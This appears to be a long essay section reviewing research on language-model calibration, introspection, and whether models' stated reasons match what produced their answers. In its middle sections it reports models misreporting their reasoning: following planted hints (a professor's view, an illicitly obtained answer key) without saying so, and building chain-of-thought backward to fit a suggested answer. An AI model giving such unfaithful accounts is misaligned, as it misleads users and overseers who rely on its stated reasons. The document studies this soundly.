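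This is compatible with the finding that chain of thought breaks calibration, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a model attempts many math problems 10 times each, and on every problem it gets the right answer 6 times and four different wrong answers once each. The most common answer is always right, but only 60% of the attempts agree with it, so the model is underconfident by 40 points on Nakkiran and colleagues' measure.

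Now suppose the model also states its confidence after each attempt. Out of 100 attempts, it gives 90% for 60, of which 54 are right, and 15% for the other 40, of which 6 are right. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. The share of answers that agree describes what the model tends to do with a problem, whereas confidence stated afterward can reflect how a particular attempt went. Finlay and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, and scored each number against the matching kind of success. Its calibration error on math problems was 52.5% lower than with the best method that used a single estimate.

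Studies disagree about whether more reasoning improves calibration. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 and found that they were typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Their confidence in wrong answers rose further when reasoning effort was set higher. The overconfidence is compatible with the results of Yoon and colleagues, who found only that reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the effect of effort is harder to reconcile with those results. Perhaps longer reasoning about a fact the model hasn't learned mostly produces more reasons for its guess.

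Mei and colleagues also had a model look for flaws in a finished chain of thought. In one case, a model had answered with 75% confidence that the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a piece from Richard Serra in 1961. The correct year was 1969. The review turned up guesses from Serra's biography in the reasoning, and the confidence fell to 20%. Such reviews improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's worse.

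### Training a model to report its confidence

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for a combination of accuracy and honest confidence. If the model stated a confidence p, it received 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right was q, its expected reward was

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)²

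The reward is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly, as with the Brier score. But the q² term also makes the reward higher for answers that are more likely to be correct, so a model that answered "the Eiffel Tower" to every question with 0% confidence would get no reward.

The training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating 35.8% confidence in every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model could tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones. Before training, it gave 88.6% of its wrong answers with more than 70% confidence, and afterward only 3.9%.

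Guo and colleagues also compared the model's activations before and after training. The main structure of the activations had changed little, and the model's output had changed mostly in the confidence it stated. They conclude that the model already had a weak internal signal of whether its answer was right and that training taught it to express that signal. If so, a model's stated confidence before this training can seriously understate how much information it has about its own mistakes.

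### Whether different measures of confidence agree

If sampling and stated confidence both measured how sure a model is, they should usually agree. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a test of whether they do. A model that gives 1961 as someone's year of birth in nearly every sample should state the year without hedging, and a model whose samples contradict one another should hedge. A score of 1 means that the wording matches the spread of answers perfectly, and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. The best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

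Researchers also disagree about which measure is more useful. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement among sampled answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but took about ten times as much computation. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that stated confidence did better on 100 trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for another, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three extra samples. Three samples give a rough measure, with at most four possible levels of agreement, so this result doesn't show that agreement among 50 samples would do worse than stated confidence.

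But more samples wouldn't fix every problem that Meyer and colleagues found. In four of one model's nine errors, and two of the other's eight, all the extra samples matched the wrong answer. A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it every time. Stated confidence also changed by 4 to 8 points on average when the request for it used different but equivalent words.

### Whether confidence responds to evidence

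A person who understands a subject should become more confident when she sees good evidence for her view and less confident when she sees evidence against it. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, by adding different kinds of text to science, trivia and math questions. The models' confidence rose when the text correctly supported the answer. It also tended to be higher when the same claim came from a reputable source than from an anonymous post.

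The models handled bad evidence poorly. On math problems, GPT-3.5 stated an average confidence of 74% with no help and was right 8% of the time. Given a false explanation, its confidence rose to 93% and its accuracy fell to 2%. GPT-4o did somewhat better, since its confidence fell from 92% to 88%, but its accuracy was only 17%. GPT-3.5 may well have accepted the false explanation and become confident in a new answer. That would be a mistake about whom to trust, but not necessarily a failure to respond to evidence.

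Adding an irrelevant passage to science questions lowered GPT-3.5's confidence in its answers from 85% to 71%. Kim and colleagues rightly count this as a departure from rational belief, since by the rules of probability a passage unrelated to a question shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the answer. But the passage also distracted the model, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. The drop in confidence was therefore roughly right as a forecast of the model's own performance, though the passage gave no evidence about the answer.

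If the doctor mentioned the patient's favorite television program and the model became less sure of losartan, its lower confidence might be well calibrated, but the change would suggest that the model wasn't reasoning only from what causes the cough.

### Forecasting events that haven't happened yet

Most tests of calibration use questions whose answers might appear in the training text. Forecasting avoids this problem because nobody knows the answers when the model gives its probabilities. AI entrants in forecasting contests usually combine a language model with software that searches for news and organizes the work, so their results reflect the whole system.

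*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

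ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), shows similar progress. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025 and the best language model had 0.101. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, thought the two were probably equal, as it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

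These results are much better evidence of competence than good calibration alone, since a bot that always gave the average frequency would lose badly to the professionals. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a perfect record means little if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so it makes sense to test forecasters against one another.

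It is less clear how the bots do it. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found none that reliably beat this price. The superforecasters' median and a forecaster called Cassi came closest. Two forecasters who stay close to the market price will get similar scores, even if only one could have worked out the probability without seeing the price.

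This objection applies only to questions with a market price. But researchers can't tell from a score whether a bot reasoned about what causes an event or found a good summary of what other people expect. Someone who thinks understanding is competence may not mind, because finding and weighing other people's opinions is also a skill. On the internal-model view, researchers would need to see how the forecast changed when they altered the facts behind it.

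### Whether models have degrees of confidence at all

So far, "confidence" has meant whatever number a researcher measured. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a claim a "credence". For example, a person might be 80% sure that losartan will help. On one view, a credence is a real mental state that, together with a person's desires, causes her actions. On another, it is only a convenient way to summarize her choices.

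Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who say a model is confident usually mean it literally. Many of these researchers want to make models honest, and a model that merely imitated a well-calibrated person wouldn't be honest about its own state. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that models have credences, or degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive. Probes can partly predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true, but that doesn't show that the model believes the statement, or how strongly.

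Keeling and Street also doubt that any of the usual methods would measure credences if models had them. A model picks the words of its report partly at random, so one that was 80% sure might write "60%" by chance. Taking many samples helps, but the user can change how much the samples agree by adjusting the temperature or restricting the model to its most probable tokens. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, normally 1, without that restriction. Even then, they see no established reason why agreement between samples should reveal a credence.

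Token probabilities have a different problem, which is that they apply to words rather than claims. Suppose a researcher asks whether losartan will help and takes the probability of "Yes" as the model's credence. That ignores "yes" and "sure", so she might add those in. Some probability also goes to irrelevant words, so she might divide by the total for all the ways of saying yes or no. But the model may give 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably", which already expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine the two into one number. The result may also change if she rephrases the question.

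These are good reasons not to treat any one measurement as the model's credence, but weaker reasons to doubt that it has one, since people's reports also vary with the wording of a question and from day to day. Keeling and Street themselves accept that a person's reported confidence may be only roughly right. Nakkiran and colleagues have since supplied part of the missing mechanism, which explains why agreement among answers matches accuracy but not why that agreement should express a belief.

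Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied Gemma 3 27B, whose stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated, to find out whether it works out its confidence only when it has to state it or already has an estimate by the time it finishes an answer. They found a representation of confidence at the line break just after the answer, before the model states its confidence. When they copied the activations at that position from a question the model was unsure about into one it was sure about, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. Swapping activations between two questions it was equally sure about had a much smaller effect.

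This representation also predicted the stated confidence better than token probabilities alone could. The model therefore seems to have assessed how well the answer fit the question, separately from how probable its words had been. This could allow it to detect a mistake after making one.

This internal state does part of what a credence should do, because it comes in degrees and causes the model to report a certain confidence. But a person's credence also affects what they do, so a state that affected only the number the model wrote would be a poor candidate for a belief. If the doctor's model became less sure of losartan, for example, it should also be more willing to check a reference or ask when the cough began.

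### Which findings would count as self-knowledge

A model has self-knowledge only if its confidence depends on information about what it, in particular, can do. Recognizing that a question is hard or that an answer is probably wrong doesn't count as self-knowledge. A pharmacist who marks a student's exam, for example, may have well-founded confidence in each answer without learning anything about herself.

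Most of the evidence on stated confidence doesn't meet this standard. Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma its own answer in the prompt, and Kadavath and colleagues note that in their setup a model can't distinguish words it wrote from words someone else supplied. Gemma may therefore assess its own answer just as it would assess a stranger's. A careful reader of the chain of thought about Cleisthenes could also have become less sure when Pericles came up.

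The information behind semantic calibration is about the model itself, since it concerns which answer the model is about to give. But the researchers had to train an add-on to extract it, and they did not show that the model could report it if asked. A person who had predictable habits but couldn't predict them herself would have little self-knowledge of them.

Kadavath and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether models learn about their own abilities or only which questions are hard in general. They took two models that were about equally capable but had learned from different text, and trained each to predict which questions it could answer. If the models had learned only which questions are hard, each should have predicted the other's success as well as its own. Instead, they were somewhat better at predicting their own. They also seemed to generalize better when trained on which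 questions they could answer themselves than on which the other model could answer, though this effect was small. These results are evidence of some self-knowledge, but most of what the models had learned apparently applied just as well to another model.

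## Whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer

A model could estimate exactly how likely its answer is to be right without being able to identify why it gave that answer. If the doctor asks why it recommended losartan, it will probably give the reason that losartan doesn't block the enzyme that breaks down bradykinin. This is a good reason to prescribe losartan, and she can check it in a textbook, but she can't find out there whether it led the model to recommend the drug.

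Suppose a pharmacist recommends losartan because a salesman took him to lunch. When the doctor asks why, he explains how the drug works. His explanation is true and justifies the prescription, but it isn't why he recommended the drug. Philosophers call the missing connection the basing relation. A person bases a belief on a reason if she holds the belief because of that reason. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) gives the example of a student who answers correctly while ignoring the teacher's explanation. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the answer, which the pharmacist's does not.

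The doctor can treat this patient well without knowing about the lunch. But the next patient's cough began a month before she first took lisinopril. Someone who had reasoned from the enzyme would hesitate, but the pharmacist will recommend losartan again. The doctor can use the justification to judge whether this answer is a good one, but she needs to know the cause to predict the next.

### What Claude said about adding 36 and 59

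In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced the computation behind this answer, they found that the model had instead made a rough estimate of the sum and calculated the last digit separately.

The researchers think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its own method of adding because that method gave correct predictions. Nothing in the training made the explanation match the method. The schoolbook method is still a valid justification for 95, so the false explanation does no harm here.

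Researchers asked a model for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, and mentioned that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model's chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it, and multiplied by 5 to get 4. Internally, the model had worked backward from the suggested 4 to 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different result, the model arrived at that one instead. But when they asked for the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate, it gave the right answer whatever they suggested. The same model can therefore follow its chain of thought on one problem and construct it to fit an answer on another, and a reader may not be able to tell which it did.

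### Hints that models use and don't mention

Tracing a computation is slow, so most researchers test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that could change the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue made a model switch to the suggested answer, another model judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the cue's influence, which required more than repeating the professor's opinion.

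DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cited the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model without reasoning training. It cited a less obvious cue, a black square, 25% of the time. The researchers had put the square beside the right answer in several easy examples and then beside one option in the real question. When a user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", models that changed their answers almost never gave the user's doubt as the reason.

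One question asked which culture people used to call the temple-mound builders. The correct answer is the Mississippian, but a professor preferred the Hohokam. One response went along with the professor without mentioning him, and falsely associated the Hohokam with the temple mounds. This would mislead a reader about both archaeology and the model's reasons for its answer.

Some of the explanations that don't mention the cue left nothing out, because models also switched answers by chance on about 1% to 5% of questions. If a model switches on 15% of questions with a cue and 3% without one, up to a fifth of its switches with the cue might have nothing to do with the professor.

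Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, and

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't reliably more faithful. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for R1 was 74.8%. He attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints and partly to the judging model's criteria for an acknowledgment.

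How the answers are scored matters a great deal. Young scored them in two ways. In one, a model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a response counted if it contained certain keywords, and a panel of models judged only the rest.

| Hint | Model as judge | Keywords first |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
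| The question's data include an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models almost always acknowledged the professor by the looser standard, but only about half the time by the stricter one, probably because many of them mentioned his opinion and then argued as if it had made no difference. The stricter standard is closer to what faithfulness means, though it relies on one model to interpret what another wrote.

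A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. Keywords referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, which may be too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. But the doctor would want to know that the model had relied on a professor's opinion. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found that in 11.8% of the cases where a model followed a misleading hint, neither the chain of thought nor the final answer acknowledged it.

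Researchers can also plant the cause in the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted thoughts into a model's chain of thought. One example was that it should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, the inserted thoughts affected what models wrote, but the models didn't report this influence.

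Training may encourage models to leave out the cue. Developers often reward assistants for responses that people like, and a response that says "I'll go with the professor" looks weak. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses as a reward model would, and it gave higher scores to the ones that hid the cue. Their evidence is indirect because they couldn't test the reward models that developers use.

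A model may also have no single thought to report. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias at many steps, each of which looks reasonable. Researchers can check this by restarting the reasoning many times from different points and seeing where the final answers begin to shift. If the professor's opinion made twenty small judgments slightly more favorable to D, a model could report all of them accurately and still leave out the opinion's influence.

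### Telling self-access from a good guess

A model that names the right cause might still have guessed it. A person knows she is hungry without watching herself eat, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could report whether its temperature setting was high or low. Another model that read the same prompt and text could tell just as well, so the report was not evidence of privileged access.

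In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behavior better than another model can. They trained a Llama model on many correct answers to questions about its own behavior, such as whether it would continue a series of numbers with an even or an odd number, then tested it on new kinds of task. Llama could have scored well just by learning its habits from the examples, so they also trained GPT-4o on the same examples. GPT-4o was more capable overall, but Llama's predictions about itself were 17 percentage points more accurate. Because both had learned from the same examples, the difference is good evidence that Llama used information GPT-4o didn't have.

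Llama may simply have computed its answer internally and then checked whether the number was even. Someone can likewise find out how she would finish a sentence by finishing it in her head. This gives her a kind of access to herself, but it shows her what she would say, not why. The access is also limited, since the models couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as stories.

Two other experiments come closer to reasons. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to have a tendency, such as taking risks, and found that the models could describe it when asked. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision, and the models reported those weights accurately, much as a person choosing an apartment might say that she cares twice as much about light as about rent. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed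 them from general knowledge of how people decide. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider this experiment well controlled, but note that the models may have stored a fact about themselves during training instead of observing the decision as they made it. But a stored fact can still be a true account of one's reasons, and most people rely on one when they say, for example, that they never buy red shoes.

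Other results are negative. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a study that compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they gave those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. Singh and colleagues also reexamined an experiment in which a model learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from its activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well as the model, so the model could have succeeded without information about its activations.

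### Noticing a planted thought

A more direct test changes a model's internal state and asks the model whether it noticed. Researchers record the model's activations for a concept such as "bread", subtract its typical activations to get a vector v, and add this to the activations h while the model is working:

h′ = h + αv

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected thoughts into Claude models at adjustable strengths, told the models this might happen, and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the thought about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. It usually reported the thought before writing anything related to it, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own words.

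Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection. A model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. A model that has learned to call itself a language model meets only the first condition. The state must also influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, so it isn't enough for a model to write "I am thinking about love" just because a planted tendency makes it write "love". Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this last condition, and adds that the models may have invented much of what they said about their supposed experiences.

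Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large public models and 821 concepts. The models often detected an injected concept without identifying it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. Under one setting, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, so some of its reports of injected thoughts probably came from a tendency to say yes. But it reported injected thoughts more than 29% of the time, which suggests it did detect something.

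Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect the injection itself. They added trials that left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had done well in the original test often reported these as injections too. Both models still confused the two kinds of trial when they had a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt. The models may have noticed only that something was odd.

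*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how this works in Gemma 3 27B. Some features respond to disturbances in many directions and switch off other features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". A separate, later mechanism names the concept. The ability to detect disturbances is absent from base models and appears when developers train a model on preferences between responses. When the researchers removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%, so the model can detect more than its ordinary answers suggest.

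This ability is narrow, though. A patient who can tell that something in her body has changed may not know which drug caused it. Similarly, a model's ability to detect a planted "bread" doesn't show that it can identify whether the enzyme or a professor's opinion led it to losartan.

### People who misreport their reasons

In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only heard about an experiment tended to give the same explanations as those who had taken part. Binder and colleagues made the same comparison with GPT-4o, but Nisbett and Wilson's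 participants had no advantage over strangers.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give a person the photograph she had rejected, then asked why she had chosen it. People usually didn't notice the swap and confidently explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a detail that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

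Lindsey did something similar to Claude Opus 4.1 by inserting the word "bread" into the conversation as if it were the model's reply. When asked about it, the model said the word was an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as its own. It had apparently checked what it was representing before the reply, which the people with the photographs failed to do. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because a stray "bread" is much easier to spot than a swapped face.

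The shoppers were wrong about their own minds, but nobody concludes from this that they don't understand stockings. A pharmacologist who is equally wrong about her own mind can still understand the cough. By the same standard, Claude may understand addition even though its story about carrying the 1 shows that it doesn't know how it adds.

The same standard also counts against models in some cases. A pharmacologist who drops the right answer because a professor disagrees, and then invents a fact to defend the wrong one, isn't using her understanding of the cough at that moment, even if she might on another day. The temple-mound answer was a failure of this kind. The pairs of stockings were identical, but in that question the model had a good reason to choose one option over the others.

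A model's explanation is weaker evidence of understanding than a person's, because the model may have learned the explanation from text and the skill in some other way. But an unfaithful explanation, one that misstates how the model reached its answer, doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding.

On Brandom's account, a reason is something a speaker can defend rather than a report of what happened in her head. Someone who thinks understanding requires being able to give reasons might therefore say that none of this matters. That is a fair reply for a single conversation, but a person who commits herself to a reason should also act on it in the next case. If the model cites the enzyme and then recommends a drug that blocks it, the doctor has good grounds to think that the model never relied on the enzyme.

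### When success and explanation come apart

A model's explanation can also be wrong about the world, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Chacón Sartori had Claude Opus 4.5 work on two technical problems and explain each change it made. In one, it tried to make programs run faster but saw only indirect measurements of what the processor was doing. In the other, it adjusted the training of a neural network and could see the training's progress directly.

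| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a neural network | 60% | 90% |

The model predicted that its changes to one program would speed it up by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program did get faster, by 1.3% at best, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed. While tuning a network, the model recognized that a new method had made training unstable, but its fix increased the error by about 52%.

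Chacón Sartori explains the difference by how much of the cause the measurements reveal:

gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the causes, and I(O; C) is how much of it the observations remove. If four mechanisms are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. Measurements that rule out two of them remove 1 bit, so half the uncertainty remains and the gap is 0.5. When the gap is large, a model has to rely on what usually works according to its training text, so it may give good advice for the wrong reason. This explanation is plausible, but the two tasks differ in other ways, such as how many settings the model could change.

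Chacón Sartori concludes that language models lack a proper basing relation, and calls them the opposite of a craftsman who acts well but can't explain himself. The percentages don't establish this. If both rates cover the same changes, at least 31% of the changes to programs succeeded with an explanation that didn't match. But in the tuning task, at least 50% of the changes succeeded with a matching explanation. The model could have based every choice there on its diagnosis and still failed often, just as doctors can correctly identify a disease and fail to cure it. To test for basing, a researcher would have to change the diagnosis and see whether the remedy changed too.

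### Proofs whose reasons stand on their own

In mathematics, how an answer was produced can be irrelevant. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

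Each line of a proof has to follow from earlier lines or from the axioms by fixed rules, so the proof contains every reason the conclusion needs. A step would be just as valid if Claude had found it by analogy, by trial and error or by a method it would describe wrongly. An unfaithful account of how Claude found the proof would mislead historians and psychologists, but it couldn't make the theorem false.

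Lean can't give the same protection in medicine. It could check that "losartan doesn't cause this cough" follows from two premises: only drugs that block the enzyme cause this cough, and losartan doesn't block the enzyme. But it couldn't check whether the first premise is true, or whether this patient has that kind of cough. The doctor has to rely on someone's judgment for that, so it matters how the judgment was reached.

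A system can also have a complete set of reasons without understanding them. The program that checks a Lean proof goes through every step without understanding any of them. A person could confirm any one of the proof's 17 million lines without seeing why the hypothesis is true. A shorter version, with 76,000 lines, appeared on November 25. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he confirmed both versions with computer checks. The shorter version doesn't make the theorem more certain, but it gives mathematicians a better chance of finding the ideas behind the proof. Whether Claude understands those ideas is a separate question, which would depend partly on whether it can use them to prove something else.

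### Reasons that a tool reads out

Researchers can sometimes find the reason that produced a model's answer even when the model can't state it. When they traced how Claude added 36 and 59, they explained the answer better than Claude did. One might argue that the reasons were in the model all along and that researchers only used the tracing tool to put them into words.

On the view that understanding requires being able to give one's reasons, it isn't enough for someone else to discover them. If a brain scan showed which features of a chick a chicken-sexer responds to, the scientist who read the scan could explain the sexer's choices, but the sexer still couldn't. Telling him the result wouldn't help much at first, because he would only be repeating it on her authority, like the patient who says "because of bradykinin". The same applies to a model that reads a report on its own activations.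 By Lindsey's conditions, the model wouldn't be introspecting either, because the information would come from outside it.

The tool's explanation also needs checking with the same kind of intervention that Millière and Buckner require for probes. Otherwise, it could be plausible but no more faithful than the model's own explanation.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights denied that anyone had planted a concept in its earlier activations, even when there were clear signs that it had detected the concept. The researchers found these signs with the logit lens, a method that converts activations partway through the network into probabilities for words. The signs faded in the last layers. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to planted concepts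 rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

This suggests that we can reasonably say a model can articulate a reason if an ordinary question or encouragement gets the model to state it and the statement changes when the reason does. Qwen's detection of a planted concept nearly meets this condition, but Claude's method of addition doesn't, on the evidence so far. The distinction matters less on the internal-model view, because on that view a model can understand something through a mechanism that only a researcher can describe.

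### Testing the explanation of the cough

The doctor's model gives the enzyme as its reason for recommending losartan. Researchers could test this by asking the model about invented drugs and independently varying whether each drug leaves the enzyme alone and whether a professor recommends it. Suppose the model prescribed the drugs at these made-up rates.

| | Professor recommends the drug | Professor recommends another |
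|---|---|---|
| Drug leaves the enzyme alone | 90% | 40% |
| Drug blocks the enzyme | 60% | 10% |

The enzyme raises the rate by 30 points in each column, so the model's explanation gives a real cause. But the professor raises it by 50 points in each row, so an explanation that mentions only the enzyme is true but leaves out the larger influence. Hint experiments that score each answer as faithful or unfaithful can miss this, because an answer may have several causes.

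Next, the researchers could change what causes the model's answer and check whether its explanation changes too. If further training made the model ignore professors, without teaching it to say so, a model that explains itself faithfully should stop citing them. If switching off its representation of the enzyme changed the recommendation but the model still cited the enzyme, it would be reciting an explanation that didn't depend on what produced the recommendation.

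To find out whether the model knows its reasons by looking inward, the researchers would also need to compare it with a second model. They could show the second model thousands of the first one's prescriptions and then ask it which facts had influenced each new one. If the second model did as well, the first model's explanations might still be faithful, and the doctor could rely on them. But the first model might have no better access to its reasons than an outside observer has.

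## Whether any test can tell understanding from imitation

Most people who rely on a model can only ask it questions and judge the answers. They can't switch off parts of it or train a second model to predict its prescriptions. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether answers alone could ever show understanding.

### Turing's test and Block's machine

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if the judge can't tell. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. According to Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 had met that standard by 2023. In a later survey, they write that models reliably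 pass short, controlled versions of the test.

The judge is a weak point of the test. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone mentioned a father, it might ask what else came to mind about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), points out that a judge could also be too harsh and reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. He therefore improves the test before he criticizes it. In his version, a machine counts as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might say, including things the judge never thinks of.

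Block then describes a machine that would meet this standard with no intelligence. Suppose a team of programmers writes down every typed conversation that could take place in an hour and keeps the ones in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends back the next line. The programmers have done all the thinking in advance. If they also stored the right confidence percentages, the machine would be well calibrated, like the LOOK-UP program for falling objects.

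Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. The processing doesn't have to be like a human's. If Martians wrote journal articles and made movies as people do, but thought by quite different mechanisms, Block would still call them intelligent. He doesn't consider his lookup machine intelligent, because nothing in it works out a reply.

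*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument, holding that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine does behave oddly in one way, since it runs out of replies once its hour is up. But Block could give it a longer table, so this difference seems too small to justify the whole judgment.

### How large the table would have to be

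Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a machine that takes its replies from a stored table could keep talking. People speak at about 200 words a minute, and he assumes 5 bits of information per word, which gives about 16.7 bits a second. A conversation of t seconds can therefore go in roughly 2^(16.7t) different ways, and the table must hold all of them. For an hour-long conversation, that number has about 18,000 digits.

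Shieber generously fills the entire universe with memory and puts one bit in every Planck volume, an unimaginably small unit of space. This gives about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The longest conversation the table could cover is then

log₂(5 × 10¹⁸³) ÷ 16.7 ≈ 37 seconds

A universe ten times older, and so ten times wider, would add less than a second. Because signals also need time to cross the memory, the real limit is about 27 seconds. With a more ordinary storage density of a terabit per cubic centimeter, a machine one mile in radius would run out in under 6 seconds.

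Block can accept all of this, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and even an impossible machine can be a counterexample to a definition. But the doctor wants to know whether good answers are evidence of understanding, and a machine that can't exist gives her no reason to doubt that they are.

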